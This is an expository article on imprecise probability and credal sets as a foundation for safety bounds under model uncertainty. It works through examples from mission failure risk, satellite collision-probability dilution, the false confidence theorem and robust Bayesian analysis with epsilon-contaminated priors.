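# Imprecise probabilities as a foundation for safety guarantees under model uncertainty

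## What does a safety bound over a set of probabilities say?

A safety guarantee is usually an upper limit on the probability that something bad happens. Analysts compute that limit from a probability model, which assigns a probability to every outcome they have thought of. Imprecise probability is a family of methods that replace the single model with a set of models and report the range of answers across the set. The idea has roots in philosophy and statistics, and economists, optimization researchers and control engineers have their own versions. It is attractive for safety work because a limit that holds for every model in the set still holds when the best-guess model is wrong, as long as the correct model is in the set.

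### A guarantee under one model

The statement "under model P, the probability of harm is at most 1 percent" is a claim about P. It remains true even if the real process follows a different distribution, under which the probability of harm is 40 percent. The 1 percent bound therefore doesn't limit the real frequency of harm without a further premise relating P to the real process.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote this dependence as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

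P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

and a risk report supplies only P(X | A). In their example a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader might give the argument a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and give catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is. The total then comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

The correction is proportionally largest for very small probabilities. For a 1 percent limit, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw adds at most about a tenth of a percentage point, even if the flaw makes harm certain. A one-in-ten chance of a flaw could push the limit to nearly 11 percent. P(X | not A) is hard to estimate because the analyst has no model from which to compute it if the original model is wrong. Ord and colleagues think accurate values for it are very unlikely in practice. An analyst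 can avoid guessing the value by working with a set of distributions, which means writing down the alternatives to P that the evidence leaves open and bounding the probability of harm under each of them.

### Randomness, ignorance and credal sets

Misspecification means that the true process is not among the distributions the analyst considers. A single model is misspecified unless it is exactly right. Much of decision theory assumes that the correct model is among those the decision maker has posited. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) traces this assumption to the statistician Abraham Wald and calls it "often questionable". In learning theory, the same assumption is called realizability.

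A set of distributions also separates randomness in the world from ignorance about how that randomness works, which a single probability combines. Machine learning researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Economists call ignorance that nobody can put probabilities on Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) repeats a long-standing complaint that a single probability cannot distinguish indifference between two outcomes from lack of knowledge about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with two coins. Someone has watched a hundred tosses of the first, about half of them heads, and knows nothing about the second. Using single probabilities, they would give heads 0.5 for both coins. Using sets, they would give the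 single value 0.5 for the first and everything from 0 to 1 for the second. Tossing the second coin many times would reduce their ignorance about its bias, but not the randomness of the next toss.

The standard name for such a set is a credal set: a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, all of which the analyst treats as possible. (In optimization the usual term is ambiguity set.) Write K for the set. For any event A,

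- the lower probability of A is the smallest P(A) over all P in K;
- the upper probability of A is the largest P(A) over all P in K.

Lower and upper expectations work the same way, with the expected value of some quantity, such as a loss, in place of P(A). The probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so whatever holds for expectations over K also holds for the probability of harm.

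The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so guaranteeing that the probability of harm is at most 1 percent is the same as guaranteeing that the probability of no harm is at least 99 percent. If K contains only one distribution, the upper and lower probabilities are equal and ordinary probability theory applies. If K contains every possible distribution, the lower and upper probabilities of any event that is neither certain nor impossible are 0 and 1, and these bounds are vacuous because they exclude nothing.

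### The robust guarantee and its two requirements

The guarantee that replaces the ordinary one is

for every P in K, P(harm) ≤ the limit,

or, equivalently, the upper probability of harm is at most the limit. The argument from this to the real world takes one line. If the true distribution is in K, its probability of harm cannot exceed the largest in K, and that largest value is within the limit.

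A robust guarantee assumes that the set contains the truth and that the analyst computed the worst case correctly, and it is only as reliable as the weaker of these two premises. Ord and colleagues sort the faults of a risk argument into inadequate theories, inadequate models and wrong calculations. Faults of theory or model threaten the first premise, while calculation errors threaten the second. A calculation error led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones. Ord and colleagues regard one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess.

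An analyst who searches K for the worst case may miss its worst member. The reported maximum is then too low and the guarantee is false, even though the set was right. Overestimating the maximum does less damage. If K is too hard to work with, the analyst can replace it with an outer approximation, a larger and easier set that contains K. The upper bound is then still valid but looser.

The first premise is stronger than the conclusion requires, because a true distribution outside K might also give harm a probability below the limit. But an analyst who relies on that is relying on luck. The obvious remedy is to enlarge K, but adding distributions can only raise the upper probability or leave it unchanged. How data can justify a particular K is a large, separate subject.

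Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proposed a softer treatment for decision makers who suspect that their whole set is wrong. They let the worst case range over all distributions, but add a penalty that is zero inside the posited set and positive outside it:

V = the minimum over all p of [expected utility under p + penalty(p)].

The definition implies that the expected utility under any p is at least V minus penalty(p). The guarantee therefore weakens as the true distribution moves away from the set, whereas a hard-edged set gives no guarantee for a distribution just outside it. With an infinite penalty outside the set, the formula becomes the plain worst case. On their reading, someone who uses the plain worst case faces misspecification but is not concerned by it.

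### A worked example

Suppose a system has to complete a mission outdoors, and the operator requires a failure probability of at most 0.01. Weather records and test data leave three quantities uncertain: the chance s of a storm, the chance a of failure in a storm, and the chance b of failure in calm weather. The probability of failure is

P(failure) = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

| | Lowest | Midpoint | Highest |
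|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a storm, s | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Chance of failure in a storm, a | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Chance of failure in calm, b | 0.0005 | 0.00075 | 0.001 |
| Probability of failure | 0.0015 | 0.0052 | 0.0110 |

Raising a, b or s raises the probability of failure. This holds for s because failure is always more likely in a storm than in calm. The probability is therefore highest when all three are at their maximums, which gives 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095. It is lowest when all three are at their minimums, which gives 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 0.001495.

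An analyst who works with midpoints reports 0.0052 and declares the requirement met by a wide margin. But the upper probability is 0.01095, so the robust guarantee fails. The operator does not know enough to support the claim of 0.01, though the system may still be safe, since its true failure probability may be as low as 0.0015.

The calculation also shows where more knowledge would help. At the worst point, the storm term alone (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01) equals the limit, so further testing in calm weather cannot create any margin. Evidence that the chance of a storm is at most 4.5 percent would be enough to meet the limit, because the upper probability would fall to 0.00996. Evidence that the system fails in at most 18 percent of storms would also be enough.

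### What closure and convexity add

The example has four possible outcomes: storm or calm, each with or without failure. A distribution gives these outcomes four probabilities that sum to one. Each range in the table sets two linear inequalities on those probabilities. For instance, "at most 0.2 in a storm" becomes P(storm and failure) ≤ 0.2 × P(storm). The distributions that satisfy every inequality form a flat-sided solid with eight corners, one for each way of setting s, a and b to an end of its range. Only the two corners with both s and a at their highest values break the limit of 0.01.

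A closed set includes its own boundary, so some distribution in the set attains the worst case, and the analyst can identify it. If the records had shown a storm chance strictly below 0.05, no distribution in the set would reach 0.01095, but some would come arbitrarily close, so the bound would be the same.

A set of probabilities is convex if, whenever it contains p and q, it also contains every mixture λp + (1 − λ)q, with λ between 0 and 1. The expected value of any quantity under the mixture is the same mixture of the two expected values, so it lies between them, and mixing can never produce a new worst case. An analyst can therefore add all the mixtures to a set without changing the bound, and then check only the extreme points, which are the members that are not mixtures of other members. In the storm example these are the eight corners of the solid, and checking them is enough to cover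 the infinitely many distributions in it. Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that with finitely many outcomes and finitely many linear constraints, finding a lower or upper expectation is a linear program, a standard and well-understood kind of optimization problem. Larger problems are harder, and *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016) warns that a credal set can have a very large number of extreme points.

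The shortcut depends on the quantity being an expectation. It fails for variance, for example, because a loss that is certain to be 0 and a loss that is certain to be 1 each have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, study measures of this kind, including expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which banking regulators use for market risk.

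Convexity has also drawn a philosophical objection. The philosopher Isaac Levi required it of credal sets because he thought someone torn between p and q should not rule out the compromises between them. Levi recalls in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (2007) that the psychologist Duncan Luce objected in the 1970s that mixtures do not preserve independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which X and Y are independent under both p and q, with probability 1/3 each under p and 2/3 each under q. Under the even mixture each has probability 1/2, so independence would require a probability of 1/4 for both together, but the mixture gives 5/18. If X and Y are the failures of two backup pumps, the mixture contains a correlation that neither original model had. The bound on losing both pumps still holds, since 5/18 lies between the original values of 1/9 and 4/9,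 but an analyst who has added the mixtures to the set can no longer multiply the two failure probabilities as though the failures were independent under every member.

Intervals for single events contain less information than the set of probabilities they come from. For the coin of unknown bias, heads and tails both get the interval from 0 to 1, which leaves out the fact that their probabilities sum to one. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) notes that the lower expectations of all quantities together determine a closed convex set, but the lower probabilities of events generally do not. In practice, it is better to keep the whole set throughout a calculation and find the interval at the end.

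### From a bound to a choice

An analyst can use a bound to check one action against a limit, but choosing among several actions requires a decision rule. The maximin rule fits most naturally with worst-case bounds. It chooses the action whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. Suppose that in the storm example a mission earns 1 unit, a failure loses 100 and cancelling earns nothing. The expected value of going ahead is then 1 − 100 × P(failure), which ranges from −0.095 to 0.85 over the set. An analyst who uses the midpoint model launches, because the expected value there is 0.48. Under the maximin rule, the analyst cancels, because the lowest expected value of going ahead, −0.095, is less than 0.

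Maximin can favour an action that no single distribution in the set would recommend. In a numerical example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 percent, and one of six options is a sure payment of 2.35. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its lowest expected payment is 2.28, at 28 percent heads. Maximin selects the sure payment because it has the best worst case of the six. Yet whatever the chance of heads, some other option has an expected gain of at least 2.4. Whether this counts against maximin depends on how much the person choosing values a guaranteed minimum. Some other decision rules for credal sets are much less cautious.

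### Where the idea came from

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that not every probability has a numerical value, and the statistician I. J. Good later held that most subjective probabilities belong only to an interval. Levi developed a systematic theory of belief based on sets of probabilities, starting with Levi (1974), *On indeterminate probabilities*. In this theory, a credal state is a set of "permissible" probability functions, any of which a person may use to assess expected values. When evidence is thin, refusing to narrow the set can be the rational response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* credits Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, with popularizing the term "imprecise probability". Walley interpreted the lower expectation of a gamble as the most that a person is prepared to pay for it.

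In statistics, Peter Huber's contamination models also use sets of distributions. They assume that most of the data follow a specified distribution and a small fraction follow some other, unknown one. Huber's aim was to find procedures that perform acceptably whatever the unknown distribution is. The mathematics overlaps heavily with Walley's, but *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) stresses that the interpretations differ. A set that describes a person's willingness to bet need not contain any "true" distribution, whereas the robust guarantee depends on a true distribution belonging to K. A safety analyst can therefore use Levi's and Walley's mathematics but needs an interpretation closer to Huber's.

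### An interval compared with a distribution over probabilities

A Bayesian analyst might instead put a probability distribution over the uncertain quantities. Van Oosten and Wang call this distribution a second-order model, and the distributions it ranges over first-order models. To compute the probability of an event, the analyst averages the first-order probabilities using their second-order weights. This gives a single number, which does not show how widely the first-order probabilities are spread.

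In the storm example, suppose s, a and b are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges. The average probability of failure then equals the midpoint figure, 0.0052, and the system passes. Less than 1 percent of the second-order probability lies on combinations that break the limit. These results depend on the assumptions of uniformity and independence, neither of which came from the weather records or test data. If storm chance and storm damage both tend to be high in the same climate, the average goes up. The interval from 0.0015 to 0.011 contains the average probability of failure for every second-order distribution over these ranges, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one.

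A safety bound can hold even though nobody knows the exact endpoints of the interval. If the real ceiling on the storm chance is 0.04 and the analyst wrote 0.05, the guarantee is looser than necessary but still true. A mean has no such safe direction for error unless the analyst deliberately shifts it towards harm, which is already a step towards a worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the precision of the endpoints as a regress, since if one number is too precise, two numbers might be too, and the next step would be sets of sets. Its pragmatic answer is that a model should add only as many of these levels as the problem demands.

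The two approaches can also work together. Van Oosten and Wang start from a second-order model, which Bayesian updating can revise as data arrive. From it they derive a convex set of first-order models whose width depends on the decision maker's aversion to ambiguity. Under suitable conditions, the set shrinks as the second-order model concentrates. They treat misspecification separately, with an additional allowance for distributions outside the family of first-order models. A second-order model gives weight only to the first-order models it includes, so changing the weights cannot correct for leaving out the true process.

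## Why not rely on a single probability distribution?

When a Bayesian analyst averages over models to get a single probability of harm, the result can be far too low for two reasons. If none of the models describes the true process, collecting more data can make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. And if the data are poor, the calculated probability can be low only because the uncertainty is large, a problem that satellite operators call probability dilution.

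### A posterior that settles on a wrong model

Suppose an analyst considers only two failure rates for a system, 0.01 and 0.2, and starts with even odds between them, but the true rate is 0.05. Under Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 0.2 by 0.2/0.01, or 20, and each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.01 by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24. A typical run of 20 trials contains one failure and 19 successes. The successes multiply the odds in favour of 0.01 by about 57, which outweighs the factor of 20 from the failure. After 100 trials with five failures, the odds are about 193 to 1 in favour of 0.01, and after 1,000 trials with 50 failures, they are about 7 × 10²² to 1.

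The general rule uses relative entropy, a measure of how badly a model with failure rate p predicts data that really have rate q:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With q = 0.05, the relative entropy is about 0.041 for the model with rate 0.01 and 0.094 for the model with rate 0.2. In the long run, the logarithm of the odds in favor of 0.01 grows by the difference, about 0.053 per trial. The posterior (the distribution after the data) therefore concentrates on whichever candidate has the smallest relative entropy, however wrong that candidate is. The starting odds hardly matter, since someone who began 99.9 percent sure of 0.2 would typically reach even odds after about 130 trials.

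Here the better-fitting model understates the risk fivefold, while the other would have overstated it fourfold. Relative entropy measures predictive fit, regardless of which error is more dangerous. With these two candidates, the analyst settles on the 1 percent model whenever the true rate is below about 6.6 percent.

Comparing the expected and observed number of failures would expose the mistake. At a rate of 0.01, 1,000 trials should produce ten failures, give or take three, but there were 50. The posterior only compares the candidates with each other, so the analyst has to make this check separately. The check also requires enough failures to count, which is a problem when failures are rare and catastrophic.

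The usual Bayesian fix is a richer prior, which solves the problem in the example if every trial has the same chance of failure. If the analyst spreads the prior evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, then 50 failures in 1,000 trials give a posterior centred on 0.051 with a standard deviation of 0.007. But suppose the system fails in 20 percent of storms and on 1 percent of calm days, and a fifth of the trials took place in storms. The overall failure rate in testing is 4.8 percent, and more testing of the same kind narrows the posterior around that figure. If the operator then uses the system somewhere with storms on half the days, the failure rate will be 10.5 percent.

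Adding weather to the model would also fix this, but only if the analyst had thought of it. A set of priors is no better than a single one if they all omit weather. A bound on the failure rate that doesn't require modeling the missing factor helps. If engineers can show that the system fails at most 20 percent of the time in any weather, that bound covers the stormy site without a forecast, though it is nearly twice the true rate there.

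### Probability dilution

Satellite operators call a close approach between two orbiting objects a conjunction. From tracking data, analysts estimate how far apart the objects will pass and how large the error in that estimate may be. The standard calculation treats the true position as normally distributed around the estimate, in the plane perpendicular to the direction of approach. The collision probability is the share of that distribution that falls inside a circle whose radius R is the combined radius of the two objects. If the error has standard deviation σ in each direction and the estimate is a direct hit, then

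P(collision) = 1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²).

With R = 10 m and σ = 1,000 m, the result is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. In its collision avoidance handbook, NASA (2026) recommends acting when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. A predicted direct hit gives the highest probability for a given error, so with σ = 1,000 m no tracking result could reach the threshold.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, traced how the probability changes as tracking gets worse. One of their cases has a predicted miss of five times the combined radius. For R = 10 m that is a miss of 50 m, and their figures become:

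| Position error, σ | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.0021 |
| 35 m | 0.0147 |
| 200 m | 0.0012 |
| 1,600 m | 0.00002 |

At first, a larger tracking error raises the collision probability because a collision becomes compatible with the data. Beyond a certain point, a larger error lowers the probability because it spreads the distribution over more space, so less of it falls on a circle of fixed size. Taken at face value, the last row means that very bad tracking makes the satellites safe.

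Balch and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic would make sense if the paths themselves were random. If an operator fired an unreliable thruster on a satellite that was certain to collide, a bigger random push would give it a better chance of escaping. But recomputing the path from worse data does not move the satellite.

They also asked how often an alarm threshold would catch a real collision course. For a head-on collision, if tracking errors vary at random, the computed probability is about equally likely to land anywhere between zero and its maximum for that level of error. The chance of missing the collision is then roughly the threshold divided by that maximum. The table applies this to a combined radius of 10 m, at NASA's current threshold and at the threshold of 0.00044 that Balch and colleagues took from earlier NASA practice.

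| Position error, σ | Highest computable probability | Head-on collisions flagged at 0.0001 | Head-on collisions flagged at 0.00044 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.005 | 98% | 91% |
| 200 m | 0.00125 | 92% | 65% |
| 500 m | 0.0002 | 50% | none |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | none | none |

According to Balch and colleagues, errors are usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres more than a week ahead. Operators recompute the probability as new tracking data arrives, so an early low value may be revised. The danger is greatest when the error is still large at the time they must commit to a manoeuvre.

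### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues regard dilution as one case of a general defect. Their theorem concerns any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over an unknown quantity, as most Bayesian methods do. Write Bel(A) for the probability that the method gives to a claim A. Choose any true value of the quantity, and any α and p strictly between 0 and 1. Then there is a false claim A for which

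Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p,

where Pr refers to repeated draws of the data. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.99, for instance, some false claim receives at least 95 percent probability in at least 99 percent of data sets.

A single measurement with a normal error of standard deviation 1 illustrates the proof. With a flat prior, the posterior density never exceeds 0.4, so an interval 0.125 wide contains at most 5 percent of the probability. Even if that interval is centered on the true value, the analyst will be at least 95 percent sure that the true value lies outside it, whatever the data. This happens because the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must sum to one. Any probability not assigned to "collision" is therefore assigned to "no collision", even if no evidence supports it.

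Nobody would ask about an interval drawn around an unknown true value, and critics have called the affected claims trivial. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, replies that many innocuous-looking claims are affected too, and that a claim's size has nothing to do with whether it is true. This is a fair reply, but the theorem proves only that affected claims exist. An analyst has to simulate data to learn whether a particular question is among them and see how often the method misleads, as in the table above. In the satellite problem, the question itself is about a small region. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) suggests that trouble is also likely in problems covered by a 1987 theorem by Gleser and Hwang, where any interval with guaranteed coverage must sometimes be infinitely long.

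### The validity criterion

As a remedy, Balch and colleagues adopt a criterion from the statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. A method is valid if, for every false claim A and every α between 0 and 1,

Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

A valid method gives 95 percent support to a false claim in at most 5 percent of data sets. No method that yields a single distribution with a bounded density can meet this standard for all claims, but an ordinary confidence region can if the analyst uses it only to bound probabilities. For example, given a 95 percent confidence region for a satellite's position, a claim that holds everywhere in the region gets a lower probability of 0.95, and any other claim gets 0. A claim that holds nowhere in the region gets an upper probability of 0.05, and any other claim gets 1.

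For a conjunction, there are then two possible reports. If the region includes a collision, the probability of collision lies somewhere between 0 and 1, which is uninformative but doesn't overstate what is known. If the region doesn't include a collision, the probability is at most 0.05. Worse data enlarge the region, so they can change the report from "safe" to "don't know", the reverse of what dilution does.

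The practical rule is to draw an uncertainty ellipsoid around each satellite's predicted position and manoeuvre whenever the ellipsoids overlap. An ellipsoid of four standard deviations contains the true position with 99.9 percent confidence. Balch and colleagues calculate that, with ellipsoids of this size, the rule caps collisions at 0.227 percent of conjunctions, even if the two satellites' tracking errors are correlated in an unknown way. The cap would hold even if every conjunction were a real collision course, so the actual rate should be far lower. The calculation assumes that the errors are normal, unbiased and of known size. Validity protects against noise in the data, but the bound can still be false if the analyst's model of that noise is wrong.

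### Can a better single distribution avoid the problem?

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the Bayesian calculation but think a different single distribution, the confidence distribution, avoids the problem. It looks like a posterior for the miss distance, but it is built from how the measured distance would vary if the tracking were repeated, which gives it correct error rates. They simulated two satellites with a combined radius of 2 and a true miss distance of 1.99, so that the satellites just touch. As noise increased, the Bayesian method reported increasing confidence in a miss. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95 percent confidence in only about 5 percent of the simulated data sets. In one example with a measured distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, it assigned 22 percent to a collision, while the Bayesian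 posterior assigned just under 5 percent.

In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) answered Cunen and colleagues with a counterexample. Suppose the true distance is 2, and consider the false claim that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. When the data are noisy, the confidence distribution regularly gives this claim high confidence. Martin and colleagues concede that a satellite navigator cares only whether the distance is below a single value, and that the method is reliable for claims of that kind. Cunen and colleagues have therefore repaired the collision calculation, but an analyst who uses the same distribution to assess other kinds of claims is not protected against regularly giving false ones high confidence. Martin and colleagues would convert the distribution into lower and upper probabilities, which keep that protection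 for every claim.

*Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) argues that protection for the one relevant claim is enough. It also objects that when two satellites just touch, the lower probability of collision is zero in half of all data sets, so a navigator who relied on it would often fail to act. This is true of the lower probability, but a cautious navigator acts on the upper probability, which under the ellipsoid rule is 1 whenever the regions overlap.

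Many Bayesians would deny that a low probability is a mistake. If trackers know two positions only to within a kilometre, a collision is unlikely, and a low probability is correct until better evidence arrives. Suppose true miss positions lie evenly over an area much wider than the tracking error, and operators face 100,000 conjunctions, each with a computed collision probability of 0.00005. About five collisions will follow, as the probabilities imply, and the alarm threshold will have flagged none of them. A Bayesian would call the probabilities accurate because they match the collision rate across all 100,000 cases, while Balch and colleagues judge the alarm by how many of the collisions it flagged.

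Both counts are right. An insurer needs probabilities that are accurate on average, but these do not give a satellite operator a reliable alarm. The Bayesian count also depends on the prior matching the real traffic in orbit. Balch and colleagues agree that a prior based on real orbital crowding could let a Bayesian control the frequency of collisions, but they doubt that anyone will have such a prior soon. Satellite operators can at least test their probabilities against a large record of conjunctions, but no such record exists for a kind of harm that has never happened.

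A more careful choice of prior reduces dilution without removing it. The 2025 paper tested a reference prior, which statisticians design to let the data dominate. With a combined radius of 2, a measured distance of 1 and an error of 1, it gave collision a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for a flat prior. When the error rose to 100, the reference prior gave 0.016 and the flat prior gave practically zero. Martin's restatement of the theorem covers every prior in cases where the analyst has no real prior information. A richer prior is therefore enough when it contains genuine knowledge of how often things happen, and it is not enough when the analyst chose it to stand in for that knowledge. (The philosopher Adam Elga defends single probabilities on separate grounds, to do with consistent choice.)

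Both camps want better data. If two objects are on a collision course, better tracking moves the Bayesian probability of collision towards 1. Balch and colleagues also advise operators to gather more data before manoeuvring if there is time. The camps disagree about what operators should do when they must decide before better data arrive.

### What caution would cost NASA

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (2019), Hejduk, Snow and Newman measured the workload that more cautious rules would create. They took about 11,000 conjunctions from 2017 and 2018 involving twelve NASA spacecraft at around 700 km altitude. Among the conjunctions with diluted probabilities, they counted how many would require action under each of three rules.

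The standard rule calls for action when the computed collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. The maximum-probability rule recomputes that probability while shrinking the error estimate step by step, with its shape and the predicted miss held fixed, and applies the same threshold to the highest value found. In imprecise probability, this value is called an upper probability over a small set of distributions that differ only in the size of the error. The overlap rule calls for action when the 95 percent confidence ellipse touches the circle that represents a collision.

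| Time before closest approach | Standard | Maximum probability | Ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

Operators usually have to decide about two days ahead, when the maximum-probability rule doubles the number of actions for diluted events and the overlap rule multiplies it by 7.6. Diluted events make up 40 to 45 percent of the events that call for action. Hejduk and colleagues put the overall increase from the maximum-probability rule at about 1.6 times. If the overlap rule left the other events unchanged, it would raise the total roughly fourfold. Changing the confidence level to 90 or 99 percent made little difference.

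The study recommended keeping the standard rule, because manoeuvres interrupt missions and carry their own risks, such as a stuck thruster. Hejduk and colleagues also estimated that about 95 percent of potential collisions involve debris too small to track, a risk that every operator already accepts. They saw no reason to treat a badly tracked object more strictly than an untracked one, especially as a new radar was about to enlarge the catalogue of known objects three to ten times. Balch and colleagues object that this tolerates "blind risk", because the standard measure cannot distinguish an ambiguous case from a safe one.

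There is little dispute about what a collision probability means. Hejduk and Snow write in *Satellite Conjunction “Probability,” “Possibility,” and “Plausibility”* that a high probability is evidence of danger, but that a low one does not justify concluding that a conjunction is safe. NASA's analysts defend the probability as a trigger for action when manoeuvres are limited, but not as a safety guarantee.

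A larger comparison produced an even wider gap. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues, April 2025) examined 76,225 real conjunctions from NASA's records, about 12 hours before closest approach. It compared the collision probability with a p-value, which tests whether the data are compatible with a miss distance as small as the combined radius. At a threshold of 0.0001 for both measures, the p-value flagged 11,576 conjunctions, including all 315 that the collision probability flagged. Raising the p-value threshold to 0.1 cut its total to 5,246 but left out 79 of the 315. None of the conjunctions ended in a collision, so the data cannot show which measure would have flagged one.

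### Practice in 2025 and 2026

NASA's handbook of August 2026 keeps the collision probability as the main measure and 1 in 10,000 as the threshold for action. NASA's website says that values above 1 in 10 million merit attention. The handbook also recommends a manoeuvre whenever the predicted miss is smaller than the combined radius, which would apply to the predicted direct hit described earlier. But this rule would rarely help if the objects were really heading for a direct hit and the prediction had an error of 1,000 m, because the predicted miss would be smaller than the combined radius of 10 m only about once in 20,000 times.

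Missions may choose a stricter threshold, and the handbook suggests 1 in 100,000 as an example. In the same head-on case, that threshold would raise the share of collisions flagged from none to about 80 percent. The handbook also permits more conservative methods, including the one from Balch and colleagues, but describes the standard approach as a sustainable balance between safety and the burden on missions.

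Even the standard collision probability depends on who computes it. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains that NASA and the US Defense Department can calculate different probabilities for the same conjunction because they use different data, and that neither is wrong. Some commercial services already report more than one figure. Satcat's *Risk metrics* documentation describes one that flags diluted conjunctions and shows the maximum probability beside the standard one.

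## How does robust Bayesian analysis bound a conclusion over many priors?

An analyst with no good reason to prefer one prior can repeat the Bayesian calculation with every prior that seems defensible and report the range of answers. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the field as the study of how Bayesian answers respond to uncertain inputs. The range protects a safety claim against a badly chosen prior, but it protects against a wrong model of the data only if the analyst varies that model too. For some very general sets of priors, the range is so wide that it excludes nothing.

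### Updating prior by prior

The method has three steps.

1. Choose a class of priors over the unknown quantity θ.
2. Update each prior by Bayes' rule. Write L(θ) for the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if θ is the true value. Under a prior π, the posterior probability of a claim A is the average of L over the part of π where A holds, divided by the average of L over all of π:

   π(A | data) = ∫_A L dπ / ∫ L dπ.

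3. Report the smallest and largest posterior probability of A over the class.

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this the generalized Bayes rule. The data reweight the values of θ within each prior but not the priors against each other. A prior that predicted the data very badly therefore counts as much as any other, and drops out of the class only if it gave the data zero probability.

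The class must also exclude some priors from the start. If it includes every possible prior, some will be certain that A is true and others certain that A is false, and no evidence can change either. Gong and Meng note that the rule then leaves the bounds on A unchanged, however strong the data are.

### The upper bound under epsilon-contamination

A popular class begins with a nominal prior π₀ and supposes that a small fraction ε of it may be wrong. The class contains every prior of the form

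π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εQ,

where Q may be any distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, gave this class its standard treatment.

Let P₀ be the posterior probability of A under the nominal prior, and let Z be the average likelihood under that prior. Under the contaminated prior, the posterior probability of A is

[(1 − ε) Z P₀ + ε ∫_A L dQ] / [(1 − ε) Z + ε ∫ L dQ].

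Any part of Q that lies outside A increases only the denominator, so the worst Q lies entirely inside A. The same amount, ε ∫_A L dQ, then appears above and below the line. Adding an equal amount to the top and bottom of a fraction smaller than one makes it larger, so the worst Q makes that amount as large as possible by sitting where the likelihood is highest within A. If S is the highest likelihood within A, then

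upper probability of A = [(1 − ε) Z P₀ + ε S] / [(1 − ε) Z + ε S].

Suppose a system has passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and A is the claim that its failure probability p exceeds 0.001. The likelihood is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. With a uniform prior on p, Z is 1/3,001 and P₀ is 0.999³⁰⁰¹, or about 5 percent. The likelihood within A is highest just above p = 0.001, where S is about 0.0497. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives

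(0.000016 + 0.000497) / (0.000330 + 0.000497) ≈ 0.62.

A 1 percent doubt about the prior therefore raises the bound from 5 percent to 62 percent. The uniform prior spreads its weight evenly up to p = 1, and 3,000 passes rule out almost all of that range, so the average probability of the data under this prior is only 0.00033. The worst contamination puts its 1 percent just above p = 0.001, where the data have a probability of 0.05, so after the update that 1 percent outweighs the other 99 percent.

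By the same formula, keeping the upper bound at 10 percent requires a contamination of less than about 0.04 percent. If the analyst keeps the contamination at 1 percent, bringing the bound back to 5 percent takes about 7,250 failure-free tests instead of 3,000.

### How the choice of class changes the bound

*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* describes two ways to get a narrower range. An analyst can limit the shape of the contamination, for example by requiring a single peak. In the test example this is not enough, because it still allows a narrow spike just above 0.001. But if the analyst requires that the density of Q never rises as p increases, the upper bound stays at 5 percent. Any such Q is a mixture of uniform distributions on ranges from 0 to some t, and none of these uniform distributions gives A a higher posterior probability than the uniform prior does.

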